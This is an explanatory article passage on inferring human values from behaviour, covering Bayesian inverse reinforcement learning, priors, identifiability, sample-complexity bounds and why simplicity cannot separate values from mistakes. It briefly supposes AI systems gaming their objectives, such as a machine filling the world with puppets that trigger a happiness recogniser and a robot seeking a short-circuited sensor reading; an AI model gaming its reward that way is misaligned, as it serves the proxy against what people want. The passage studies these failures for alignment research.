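# Learning human values from limited data: wrong goals and the role of priors

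## What it means to infer values from behaviour

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people want from data about them, instead of pursuing a goal that programmers wrote by hand. The data can be records of what people do, their choices between two options, or examples they have labelled as good or bad. The system usually learns a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, higher for what people want more. It then looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much of this reward as possible. However, any real system has finite data, and many different reward functions fit the same data. More data corrects only some of the resulting mistakes.

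### Origins of the idea

One reason to have machines learn values is that hand-written goals tend to turn out badly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. Soares argues that such a machine would do best by producing huge numbers of animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Counting only real humans would not help much, since the machine would still maximise recognised happiness and would find another way to do so, such as drugging people. Soares compares the situation to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write down a formal criterion for a cat, but people can train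 a system on examples of cats, and perhaps they can do the same for good outcomes.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) had already described an agent of this kind. This "value learner" starts without knowing its utility function (a score for outcomes, equivalent here to a reward function), and its designers specify only what counts as evidence about it. In the central passage, quoted on the value learning page of the online forum LessWrong, the agent has "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one given everything it has observed. It rates its options by their average utility, weighted by those probabilities. In an example from *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), an agent is 3% confident in one utility function, U1, 17% confident in another, U2, and so on. It maximises 0.03 U1 + 0.17 U2 + … until further evidence shifts the weights.

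Petersen sets out a philosophical puzzle. To correct a goal, a system needs a further standard to correct it against, and that standard then looks like the real goal. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who adapted Dewey's proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), answers that the final goal never changes, and that learning changes only the system's beliefs about what the goal is. His example is a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. The machine's guesses about the contents can improve while the goal stays the same. Petersen points out that much of the difficulty remains, because somebody still has to specify what makes one guess about the envelope better than another. When the evidence is human behaviour, that means specifying how behaviour depends on values.

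### From choices to probabilities

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in the form that most later work uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The observations, called demonstrations, are lists of pairs (s, a) recording that the person took action a in state s. The learner usually knows how actions lead from one state to the next, so for any candidate reward function it can compute Q(s, a), the total reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

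What remains is the behavioural model, the assumed link from a person's reward function to what the person does. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. That is often unrealistic, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe, because people make mistakes and have limited information. A common replacement is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more probable but mistakes happen at random:

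P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available to the person in state s. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. When β = 0, every action is equally probable, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between their values multiplied by β. If this product is about 2.2, the better action has a probability of 0.9, and if it is zero, each action has a probability of 0.5.

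Much of the data on preferences consists of pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person looks at two options, A and B, and picks one. The standard formula for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two things:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options. A reward function learned from data in this or a similar way is called a reward model, and is usually a neural network trained on human comparisons. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, not its absolute level.

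Bayes' rule turns either formula into a method of inference. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to demonstrations:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to a candidate reward function R before it has any data. The behavioural model supplies the likelihood, P(D | R), which is the probability of the data D if R were the person's true reward function. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R given the data. P(D) is the same for every candidate and makes the posteriors add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir calculate the likelihood of a whole record by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. This assumes that the person follows one fixed policy throughout and is not trying things out in order to learn. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*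 (2024) notes that using a different model of the person means using a different likelihood.

The choice of prior is more open. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution for a learner that knows nothing about the rewards, a distribution peaked at zero for problems in which most states matter little, and one concentrated at very low and very high rewards for tasks with a few goal states. For an adventure game, their prior also assumes that similar states probably have similar rewards (once the player has the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked). A method can also depend on a prior without stating one. Ng and Russell's algorithm specifies no prior, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that it returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior peaked at zero, provided that the person's policy is optimal and fully known.

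### Ten walks through a park

In an invented example, a person can cross a park by a paved path or over the grass. The paved path is quicker, and the person takes it on all ten walks. The learner considers three hypotheses: the person cares about the grass, wants the quicker route, or is indifferent. The table lists the learner's prior for each hypothesis and the probability of taking the paved path if that hypothesis is true. The last two columns cover an eleventh walk, when the grass is quicker but the person still takes the paved path.

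| Hypothesis | Prior | P(paved), paved route quicker | After ten walks | P(paved), grass quicker | After the eleventh walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the grass | 0.2 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.9 | 75% |
| Wants the quicker route | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75% | 0.1 | 25% |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Multiplying each prior by the probability of ten paved choices in a row gives 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0697 for the grass, 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.2092 for speed and 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002 for indifference. Dividing each result by their total gives the percentages. Indifference is now very unlikely. The odds of grass to speed are still 1 to 3, as they were before the first walk, and another thousand walks of the same kind would not change them, because both hypotheses give every paved choice a probability of 0.9.

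The eleventh walk takes place in a new situation, where choosing the paved path is nine times as probable for someone who cares about the grass (0.9) as for someone in a hurry (0.1). Observing that choice once moves the odds that the person cares about the grass from 1:3 to 3:1, which no number of observations in the old situation could do.

A delivery robot working for this person may have to cross the park before that eleventh walk, on a day when the grass is quicker. A robot that acts on the most probable hypothesis drives over the lawn. If the person did care about the grass, the robot has incurred regret, which is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Dewey's weighted average may favour the path instead. If driving over the grass loses 10 units of reward when the person cares about it and gains 1 unit when the person wants speed, the expected gain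 is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75 (indifference is too improbable to matter), so the robot stays on the path. Ramachandran and Amir prove more generally that, in their setting, the policy that is best for the average reward function also minimises the expected loss. That is a good reason to keep the whole posterior and not only its peak. But the 25 to 75 split came from the prior, and the ten walks support it no better than a split of 75 to 25.

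### Which errors more data would cure

A person who is indifferent between the two routes will begin with three paved walks in a row one time in eight, and the learner will then assign indifference a probability of only 4%. This error comes from having too little data, and more data corrects it. After ten further walks, five of them over the grass, the probability of indifference rises to 88%. The prior favours some hypotheses at first, but its influence fades as data accumulates. If the initial odds on indifference had been ten times lower, the learner would have needed four or five extra walks, on average, to compensate. The error can still be serious, because a system may act before it is corrected. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* lists using a utility function before it has converged among the practical problems that are ignored when one assumes unlimited data.

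The tie between grass and speed is a case of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well however much of it the learner observes. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example where a person's policy keeps leading back to one state, from which the person may move by chance to either of two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the policy. With more data of the same kind, the choice between such hypotheses would still depend on the prior. It can help to have better coverage, meaning data that include the situations the system's own policy will reach. The ten walks included no days when the grass was quicker, so the robot that went out on such a day met a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those a system later meets or brings about. Skalse and Abate prove, for the usual behavioural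 models, that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that this guarantee does not carry over to new environments.

Soares worries largely that the training data for value learning will leave out cases that matter. He retells a parable about a classifier that was meant to find tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the classifier learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones and failed on new pictures. The same thing could happen with a training set in which happy people have high ratings and suffering people have low ones. If the set doesn't include puppets that imitate happiness, "happy people are good" and "happy-looking things are good" fit it equally well. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because an optimiser tends to push whatever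 its objective leaves out to extreme values. Soares would like a system to notice the gaps in its data and ask about them, but he imagines one that spends two weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than elevation, but someone or something has to put that knowledge into the system's prior.

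Misspecification is a mismatch between the truth and either the assumed behavioural model or the set of candidate rewards. In the park example, the person might want the quicker route but wrongly believe that a locked gate blocks the way over the grass. The person then keeps to the paved path even on days when the grass is quicker. The learner assumes that the person knows the park, so each such walk multiplies the odds in favour of "cares about the grass" by nine. After five walks the odds are nearly 20,000 to 1 for the wrong answer, and more data of this kind only add to the learner's confidence. A prior that favours the truth, as this one did at 3 to 1, delays the error by a walk or so. In one respect this is worse than partial identifiability, where a posterior of 25% and 75% at least shows that the matter is open, because here the posterior gives no sign of the error.

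Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, describe several everyday cases in which a learner could infer the wrong values from behaviour. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes people have full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting passwords, and the learner concludes that the person enjoys resetting them. In another of their cases, a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex. A video of the fight cannot establish whether the blow reflects his values, because it does not show the mental processes behind it. To infer any values from recorded behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about what counts as a person's preference or mistake, called a normative assumption, which observation alone cannot supply.

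The mismatch can also lie in the list of candidates. Perhaps the person takes the paved path because roses grow beside it. None of the three hypotheses mentions roses, which is the same as giving roses a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the result stays at zero however many walks are observed. The probability goes instead to whichever listed hypothesis fits least badly, which after the eleventh walk is again care for the grass. By contrast, a hypothesis that starts at one in a million can still become the most probable if the data support it strongly enough. For a designer who is unsure whether to include a candidate, leaving it out is therefore the riskier choice, though a longer list takes more computing and often more data to sort out.

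### Where evidence about these errors comes from

In the park, we could check the inferred reward against the true one. We can rarely do this with real people, so researchers rely on several partial workarounds. Proofs establish what any learner could recover under stated assumptions, even from unlimited data, so they can show that no amount of data would remove an error. They don't establish whether real people satisfy those assumptions. In simulations, researchers choose the true reward and can measure regret directly. But the simulated person usually follows a formula much like the one the learner assumes, which makes the task easier than learning from real people.

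Studies of people can test how human observers infer goals from a few actions, and whether human choices even roughly follow the Boltzmann rule. Experimenters can assign a participant a goal, but they cannot directly observe the values the participant already had. Experiments on language models show what a large network learns from small sets of examples. The network's prior comes from its earlier training, and researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. Deployed systems, such as those that choose what users see next, provide data from very large numbers of people making choices they care about. Their operators record clicks but seldom find out what users would have preferred to see.

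## Proofs for a known model of behaviour: what can be determined, and from how much data

Even if the behavioural model is right and the learner has watched someone long enough to know how often they take each action in each state, several reward functions can still fit. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that if the learner assumes optimal behaviour, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

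Other candidates have to pass a test, which Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate for a person who takes action 1 in every state and a reward that depends only on the state:

(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state i and every other action a

Here P₁(i) lists the probabilities of each next state after action 1 in state i, and Pₐ(i) does the same for action a. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state onwards. The inequality holds if no one-step switch to another action leads to better states on average. A reward of zero satisfies the inequality, and usually a whole region of other reward functions does too. Ng and Russell's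 algorithm picks the one that favours the observed policy over its alternatives by the widest margin, but they chose that criterion themselves and no observation supports it.

The Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward if the person favours any action, because a zero reward would make all actions equally probable. However, a less obvious ambiguity remains.

### Potential shaping

Take any reward function R and give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Potential shaping produces a new reward function:

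R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

When the person moves from s to s', the new function adds γΦ(s'). On the next step it subtracts Φ(s'), which one step of discounting reduces to γΦ(s'), so the two cancel. Over a whole path, the only added term left is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

In an invented example, someone can walk straight from home to the office or stop at a bakery on the way. Nothing that happens after they reach the office matters. The shaped reward function gives the bakery a potential of 10 and the other places a potential of zero, with γ = 0.9.

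| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 |
| Home to bakery | 1 | 10 |
| Bakery to office | 6 | −4 |
| Total through the bakery, γ = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 |
| Total through the bakery, γ = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 |

When γ = 0.9, the bakery route is worth 6.4 and the direct one 5 under both reward functions. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would take the bakery route about 80% of the time in either case, so even the frequency of mistakes can't show which function is correct. But the functions describe very different people. One mildly likes the bakery and cares mostly about arriving at work after a visit there, while the other loves the bakery and hates to leave.

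Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies no matter how actions change the state, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person, only two kinds of change to the reward function leave the person's behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is changing the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two cafés with equal probability, rewards of 3 and 3 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 6 and 0. Neither change alters how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so a learner with unlimited data gets the whole ranking right, including the order of the bad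 policies.

The same holds for the maximum-entropy model, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. As a rough justification, Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. An optimal traveller might choose the faster route, but someone who knows that they sometimes miss connections may prefer the direct train. The bonus captures some of this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

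Optimal behaviour determines much less. It determines the best policy but, except in trivial cases, not the ranking of the others. A person who always takes the better of two routes would do so whether the other route was slightly worse or fatal. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, choosing the better route 90% of the time implies a gap of 2.2 between the two values, and choosing it 60% of the time implies a gap of 0.4. The learner can therefore infer how much is at stake from how often the person makes mistakes, provided that it knows how the mistakes arise. Even the set of best policies can't be determined if an optimal person has two equally good routes and always uses the same one, because the learner can't see that the other is just as good.

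The size of the remaining ambiguity is easy to count. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the maximum-entropy model with rewards that depend on the state and the action. With n states and k actions, such a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. With 100 states and 5 actions, perfect knowledge of the policy fixes 400 of the 500 numbers and leaves one free for each state. Cao and colleagues also give a formula for every reward function that fits:

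R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

In this formula, π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, λ is the weight on unpredictability, and T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s'. The sum runs over all next states. The learner can put in any function v, and the result will explain the policy perfectly, with v(s) as the total value that the person expects from state s onwards. This is possible because behaviour depends on immediate and future rewards together, and the learner can't separate them from the policy alone.

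An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to choose a particular v. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted person, which amounts to making v constant. This assumption acts as an unstated prior. On the walk to work, a learner that made it would infer from the 80% preference for the bakery that entering it is worth 1.4 more than going straight to the office, whereas under the original reward function it is worth 4 less.

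### Moving to a new environment

None of this matters for choosing a policy if the learned reward is used only where the person was observed. But one of the main reasons to learn rewards, instead of copying behaviour, is to know what to do when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions can give bad predictions under the new policy.

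The last row of the table shows a harmless ambiguity becoming harmful. If a delivery service plans with γ = 0.5, because delays are worse for it than for the person, the direct route is better under the original reward function (5 against 4), but the bakery route is better under the shaped one (8 against 5). No amount of data on the person's walks at γ = 0.9 would show which route is right for the service.

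A change in what actions lead to can do the same. Skalse and Abate's example is an agent on a slippery grid, where a move to the right ends with equal probability on the square directly to the right or on one of its two diagonal neighbours. One reward function gives 1 for landing on any of these squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. For moves to the left, all the signs are reversed. Under both functions, a move to the right averages 1 and a move to the left averages −1, so the agent behaves identically. On dry ground, where every move ends where the agent aimed, the first function favours going right and the second favours left.

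Skalse and Abate prove that if the new environment's transitions differ at all from the old ones, even in one state, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions make some difference to what happens next. Such a tiny change can be so harmful because the theorems allow arbitrarily strange reward functions. For example, if γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, a potential of −150 for the bakery is enough to reverse the recommendation on the walk to work. This potential gives a reward of −134 for entering the bakery and 156 for leaving it for the office. The route through the bakery still totals 6.4 at 0.9, but at 0.89 it totals about 4.8, which is less than the 5 for the direct route.

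Hardly anyone would consider those rewards plausible, and a sensible prior would give them low probability. Skalse and Abate discuss this informally in an appendix. If the true reward function is probably simple, or zero in most places, and the learner prefers such functions, it may end up close to the truth with high probability. Behaviour must still distinguish the simple candidates from one another, and the learner needs to know the behavioural model, since a preference for simplicity helps much less when the person's rationality is also unknown. The theorems therefore show that successful transfer requires something besides the observed behaviour to exclude the bad candidates, but they don't show that transfer usually fails.

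### Observing more than one environment

More varied observations can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can recover a person's reward function up to a constant if the person acts on it under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes explicit that the discount-factor result also needs a condition on the transitions.

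The reason follows from the formula above. Each environment gives its own expression for the reward, with its own free function v. But the reward is the same in both, so the learner can set the two expressions equal:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s' | s, a) v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s' | s, a) v₂(s')

Each state and action gives one such equation, and the 2n unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂ in each state. Adding a constant to all rewards changes no behaviour, so the equations can never determine that constant. The reward is therefore determined up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent, which is the condition in *Identifiability and generalizability*. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 equations, of which 199 must be independent. Two identical environments would supply at most 100 independent equations, however long the learner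 watched. A second environment that differs only in a few places may also supply too few.

These results require that the person wants the same things in both environments and that the learner knows both discount factors. Changing someone's surroundings is usually easier than changing their patience. The reward must also depend only on the state and the action. If people care about outcomes, as on the slippery grid, the average reward for an action changes when the ground dries. Skalse and Abate point out that replacing outcome rewards with such averages is valid for only one set of transitions.

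*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments. For example, a psychologist can rearrange a maze and see where the mouse goes, and a car company can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. If the learner can set up any environment it wants, a small number is enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. (A constant reward still makes every action optimal everywhere, so the learner has to exclude it by assumption.) If only some environments are available and the learner has a fixed number of trials, it can repeatedly pick the environment it expects to reveal the most. The paper proves that this procedure comes close to the best possible use of the trials. In the park from the introduction, such a learner would have looked for a day when the grass was quicker, or blocked part of the path, instead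 of watching ten walks on which the paved path was quicker.

### How many samples the worst case needs

So far the learner has known the policy and the transitions exactly, but with finite data it can only estimate them. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies how much data a learner needs to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Estimating the whole set lets the learner put off choosing one reward function from it. The paper limits rewards to values between −1 and 1.

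In their setting, tasks last H steps, and there are S states and A actions. For each sample, the learner picks any state, action and step, then sees which state follows and what the expert would have done. It succeeds if every function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε for every state, action and step, and the other way round. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Metelli and colleagues prove that for any such method there are problems on which the expected number of samples is at least of the order

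(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

This version applies when the transition probabilities can change from step to step. If they stay the same, H² replaces H³.

In one of the hard problems, every action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, except for a single action that leads slightly more often to the first. The expert never takes that action. If the rewards for the actions themselves are equal, the first final state can't be better than the second, or the expert would have taken the unusual action. But the learner can draw this conclusion only after finding that action, which is like detecting a small bias in a coin. The number of tosses needed is proportional to one over the square of the bias. This is where the 1/ε² comes from, and it means that halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples.

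For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to 50 million × 103, or about 5 billion. Including the constants it leaves out would reduce this to about 1 million, but the theorem covers only tasks of at least 12 steps and values of δ up to 1/32. At 12 steps and δ = 0.03, it guarantees that some problem needs about 1.8 million samples. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a method that samples every state, action and step equally often, and their upper bound for it in the same case is nearly 800 billion. The two bounds grow at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but they leave a very wide range for the actual number.

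It would be a mistake to read any of these numbers as a count of human choices. The theorem treats the expert's policy as known, so the samples go into learning what the actions lead to. A learner that already has an accurate map of the environment would face a different problem. (Metelli and colleagues treat an unknown policy in an appendix.)

The amount of data needed also depends on what the learner has to find. Komanduru and Honorio study a learner that needs only one reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. They assume that some reward function makes the expert's action better than every alternative by a clear margin. Their lower bound on the number of samples is of the order n log n for n states, or about 460 for 100 states, again ignoring constants. A lower bound does not show that 460 samples are enough, and the two results measure different quantities. Still, finding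 one reward function that reproduces the expert's policy is a much more modest goal than finding the entire feasible set. That reward function can be enough for imitation, but there is no assurance that it will work in a new environment.

### Recorded data and imperfect experts

The assumption that a learner can sample any state is generous, since recordings show only the states the person visited. Metelli and colleagues expect their lower bounds to extend to learners that must follow paths through the environment. Such a learner's accuracy cannot be guaranteed in states that are almost impossible to reach, so they would measure its average error along the paths of whichever policy makes that average largest. This measure still counts errors in any state that the system's own policy would often reach. However, this setting assumes that the learner can explore the environment, and a learner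 that has only recordings cannot visit the states the person avoided.

The learner also needs default estimates for situations where it has no data. The estimator that Metelli and colleagues define assumes that an untried action leads to every state with equal probability, and that a person never observed in some state chooses all actions there equally often. These defaults are mathematically convenient, but in a real system they would act as prior assumptions about those situations.

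Assuming that the expert is optimal causes a different problem when the expert makes mistakes. Under this assumption, every action the expert takes must be one of the best available, so the feasible set depends on which actions the expert takes, not how often. Even one slip in a thousand choices is treated as optimal. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, every action eventually appears, and the set shrinks to reward functions under which all policies are equally good, so collecting more data makes the answer worse. The Boltzmann model avoids this problem by treating rare actions as probable mistakes, but it has to describe correctly how people make mistakes.

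### What structure saves and what it costs

In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 states instead of 100, the guaranteed minimum in the 12-step example rises from about 1.8 million samples to about 170 million. A room described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the window is open, has about a million states, which raises the minimum to roughly 190 trillion samples.

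In a room, opening a window has much the same effect whether or not there is a book on the table. A learner that assumes this can apply what it sees in one state to thousands of others. The hard problems in the proof have no such regularities. Metelli and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case and leave open how the amount of data required depends on the particular problem, so their bound doesn't predict how much data ordinary tasks need.

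Rewards also have structure, and a common approach writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the 20 facts about the room. The learner then has to find 20 weights instead of a separate number for each of about five million combinations of state and action. It needs to know how each policy changes the expected totals of the features, but not the exact probability of every next state. But a weighted sum of the separate facts cannot express that an open window is pleasant on a dry day and a nuisance in the rain. Like the roses in the park, that combination has a prior of zero until someone adds it as a feature.

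A prior can save data in the same way, but narrowing the candidates doesn't always make the answer more reliable. Metelli and colleagues consider the common assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In a version of their example, one action leads to state A with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise to state B, while the other action leads to each equally often. If the expert takes the first action, A must be at least as good as B. But a learner that estimates the probability at just under one half will conclude that B is at least as good as A. However small the error in the probability, the estimated set of rewards is wrong by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the assumption, the learner could have explained the choice by a small reward for the action itself, and a small error in the probability would have caused only a small error in the set.

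## Proofs for people of unknown rationality: why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The proofs in the previous section assume that the learner knows how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. Nobody knows this for real people, who make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. A learner might instead try to infer both a person's values and their mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit the data, doesn't solve the problem.

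### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing more from watching. The learner has to split this policy into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Optimal behaviour and Boltzmann rationality are examples of planners, but here the learner doesn't know which planner the person has.

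Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function. So even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that don't produce π for any reward function.

A learner that knows the behavioural model can remove most of the ambiguity by watching the person in well-chosen environments. When the model is unknown, this need not help, because a planner that ignores the reward function can also reproduce whatever the person does in the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of Hume's argument that facts never establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

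### One smoker and five explanations

Suppose a smoker called Ruth faces only two choices. When she passes a shop, she can buy cigarettes or walk past, and she walks past. When a packet is on the table at home, she can smoke or leave it alone, and she smokes. Most people would conclude that she wants to stop smoking but gives in when cigarettes are in front of her. This explanation can be written as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives +1 to walking past and to leaving the packet alone, and −1 to buying and to smoking. The planner picks the action with the higher reward unless a packet is in sight, in which case it picks the action with the lower reward.

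Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate because they fit any policy whatsoever:

- The indifferent planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere. Ruth wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else. She wants to do exactly what she does.
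- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else. She hates everything she does and always does it.

A fifth explanation reverses both signs in the reasonable one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. In Ruth's case, this explanation describes someone who wants to smoke as much as possible and usually chooses badly, but chooses well when a packet is in sight.

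The last two columns of the table show what a system would do if it inferred each reward function and then made the choices on Ruth's behalf.

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | At the shop | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop smoking | Well, unless a packet is in sight | Walk past | Leave the packet |
| Nothing | By habit | Either | Either |
| To do what she does | Perfectly | Walk past | Smoke |
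| To do the opposite of what she does | As badly as possible | Buy | Leave the packet |
| To smoke as much as possible | Badly, unless a packet is in sight | Buy | Smoke |

All five explanations predict Ruth's behaviour perfectly, but between them, their reward functions favour every possible combination of choices. Less artificial cases have the same structure. A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a system that observes someone drinking coffee every morning and infers that the person would rather not, but can't wake up without it. Another system might infer that people want heroin, since those who try it go on wanting it, and that not trying it is a mistake. Each inference combines a reward function with a theory of human error, and together they fit the observed behaviour.

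### What hedging can achieve

A system that can't identify the reward function could still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. The limit on this strategy comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. If the signal could be wrong in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether the reading in the shower is false or the one it gets for baking cakes is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a learner who knows nothing about the planner is in the same position, since the person's behaviour is then an arbitrarily distorted signal of the reward. The bound for any policy π that the system might follow is

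max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π', R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is also over all policies π'. So every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have.

The proof compares each reward function with its opposite. Suppose that the system's policy earns a total of G under R, while the best policy would earn M and the worst m. Its regret under R is M − G. Under −R it earns −G, and the best possible total is −m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, choosing the R for which this difference is largest gives the bound. The system cannot avoid it by learning, because R and −R are equally compatible with everything it observes. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1,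 so their version pairs R with 1 − R.)

In Ruth's case, the totals can range from −2 to 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A system that tosses a fair coin for each of her choices has an expected regret of at most 2, whatever she wants, and the theorem shows that no system can guarantee less. A system that doesn't randomize can have a regret of 4.

The bound takes the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, but the worst case can be just as bad with a small set of candidates. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two candidate reward functions, each rewarding a different state. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either candidate.

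Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, since the signal has no connection with the true reward if every distortion is possible. The result is a reason to state assumptions about that connection. Their positive results assume that the designers have ensured the signal is correct in some states, such as the laboratory where the agent was made, and that the number of corrupt states elsewhere is limited. They show that even with these assumptions, Bayesian agents that try to correct for the corruption can suffer nearly maximal regret.

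### Simplicity as description length

Researchers usually escape such "no free lunch" theorems by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because programs much shorter than the list can print only a tiny fraction of the possible lists.

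All compatible pairs predict the policy perfectly, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, as with grass and speed in the park. If simplicity is to identify the right pair, the right pair has to be shorter than its rivals. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program for x. The argument that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair has three steps:

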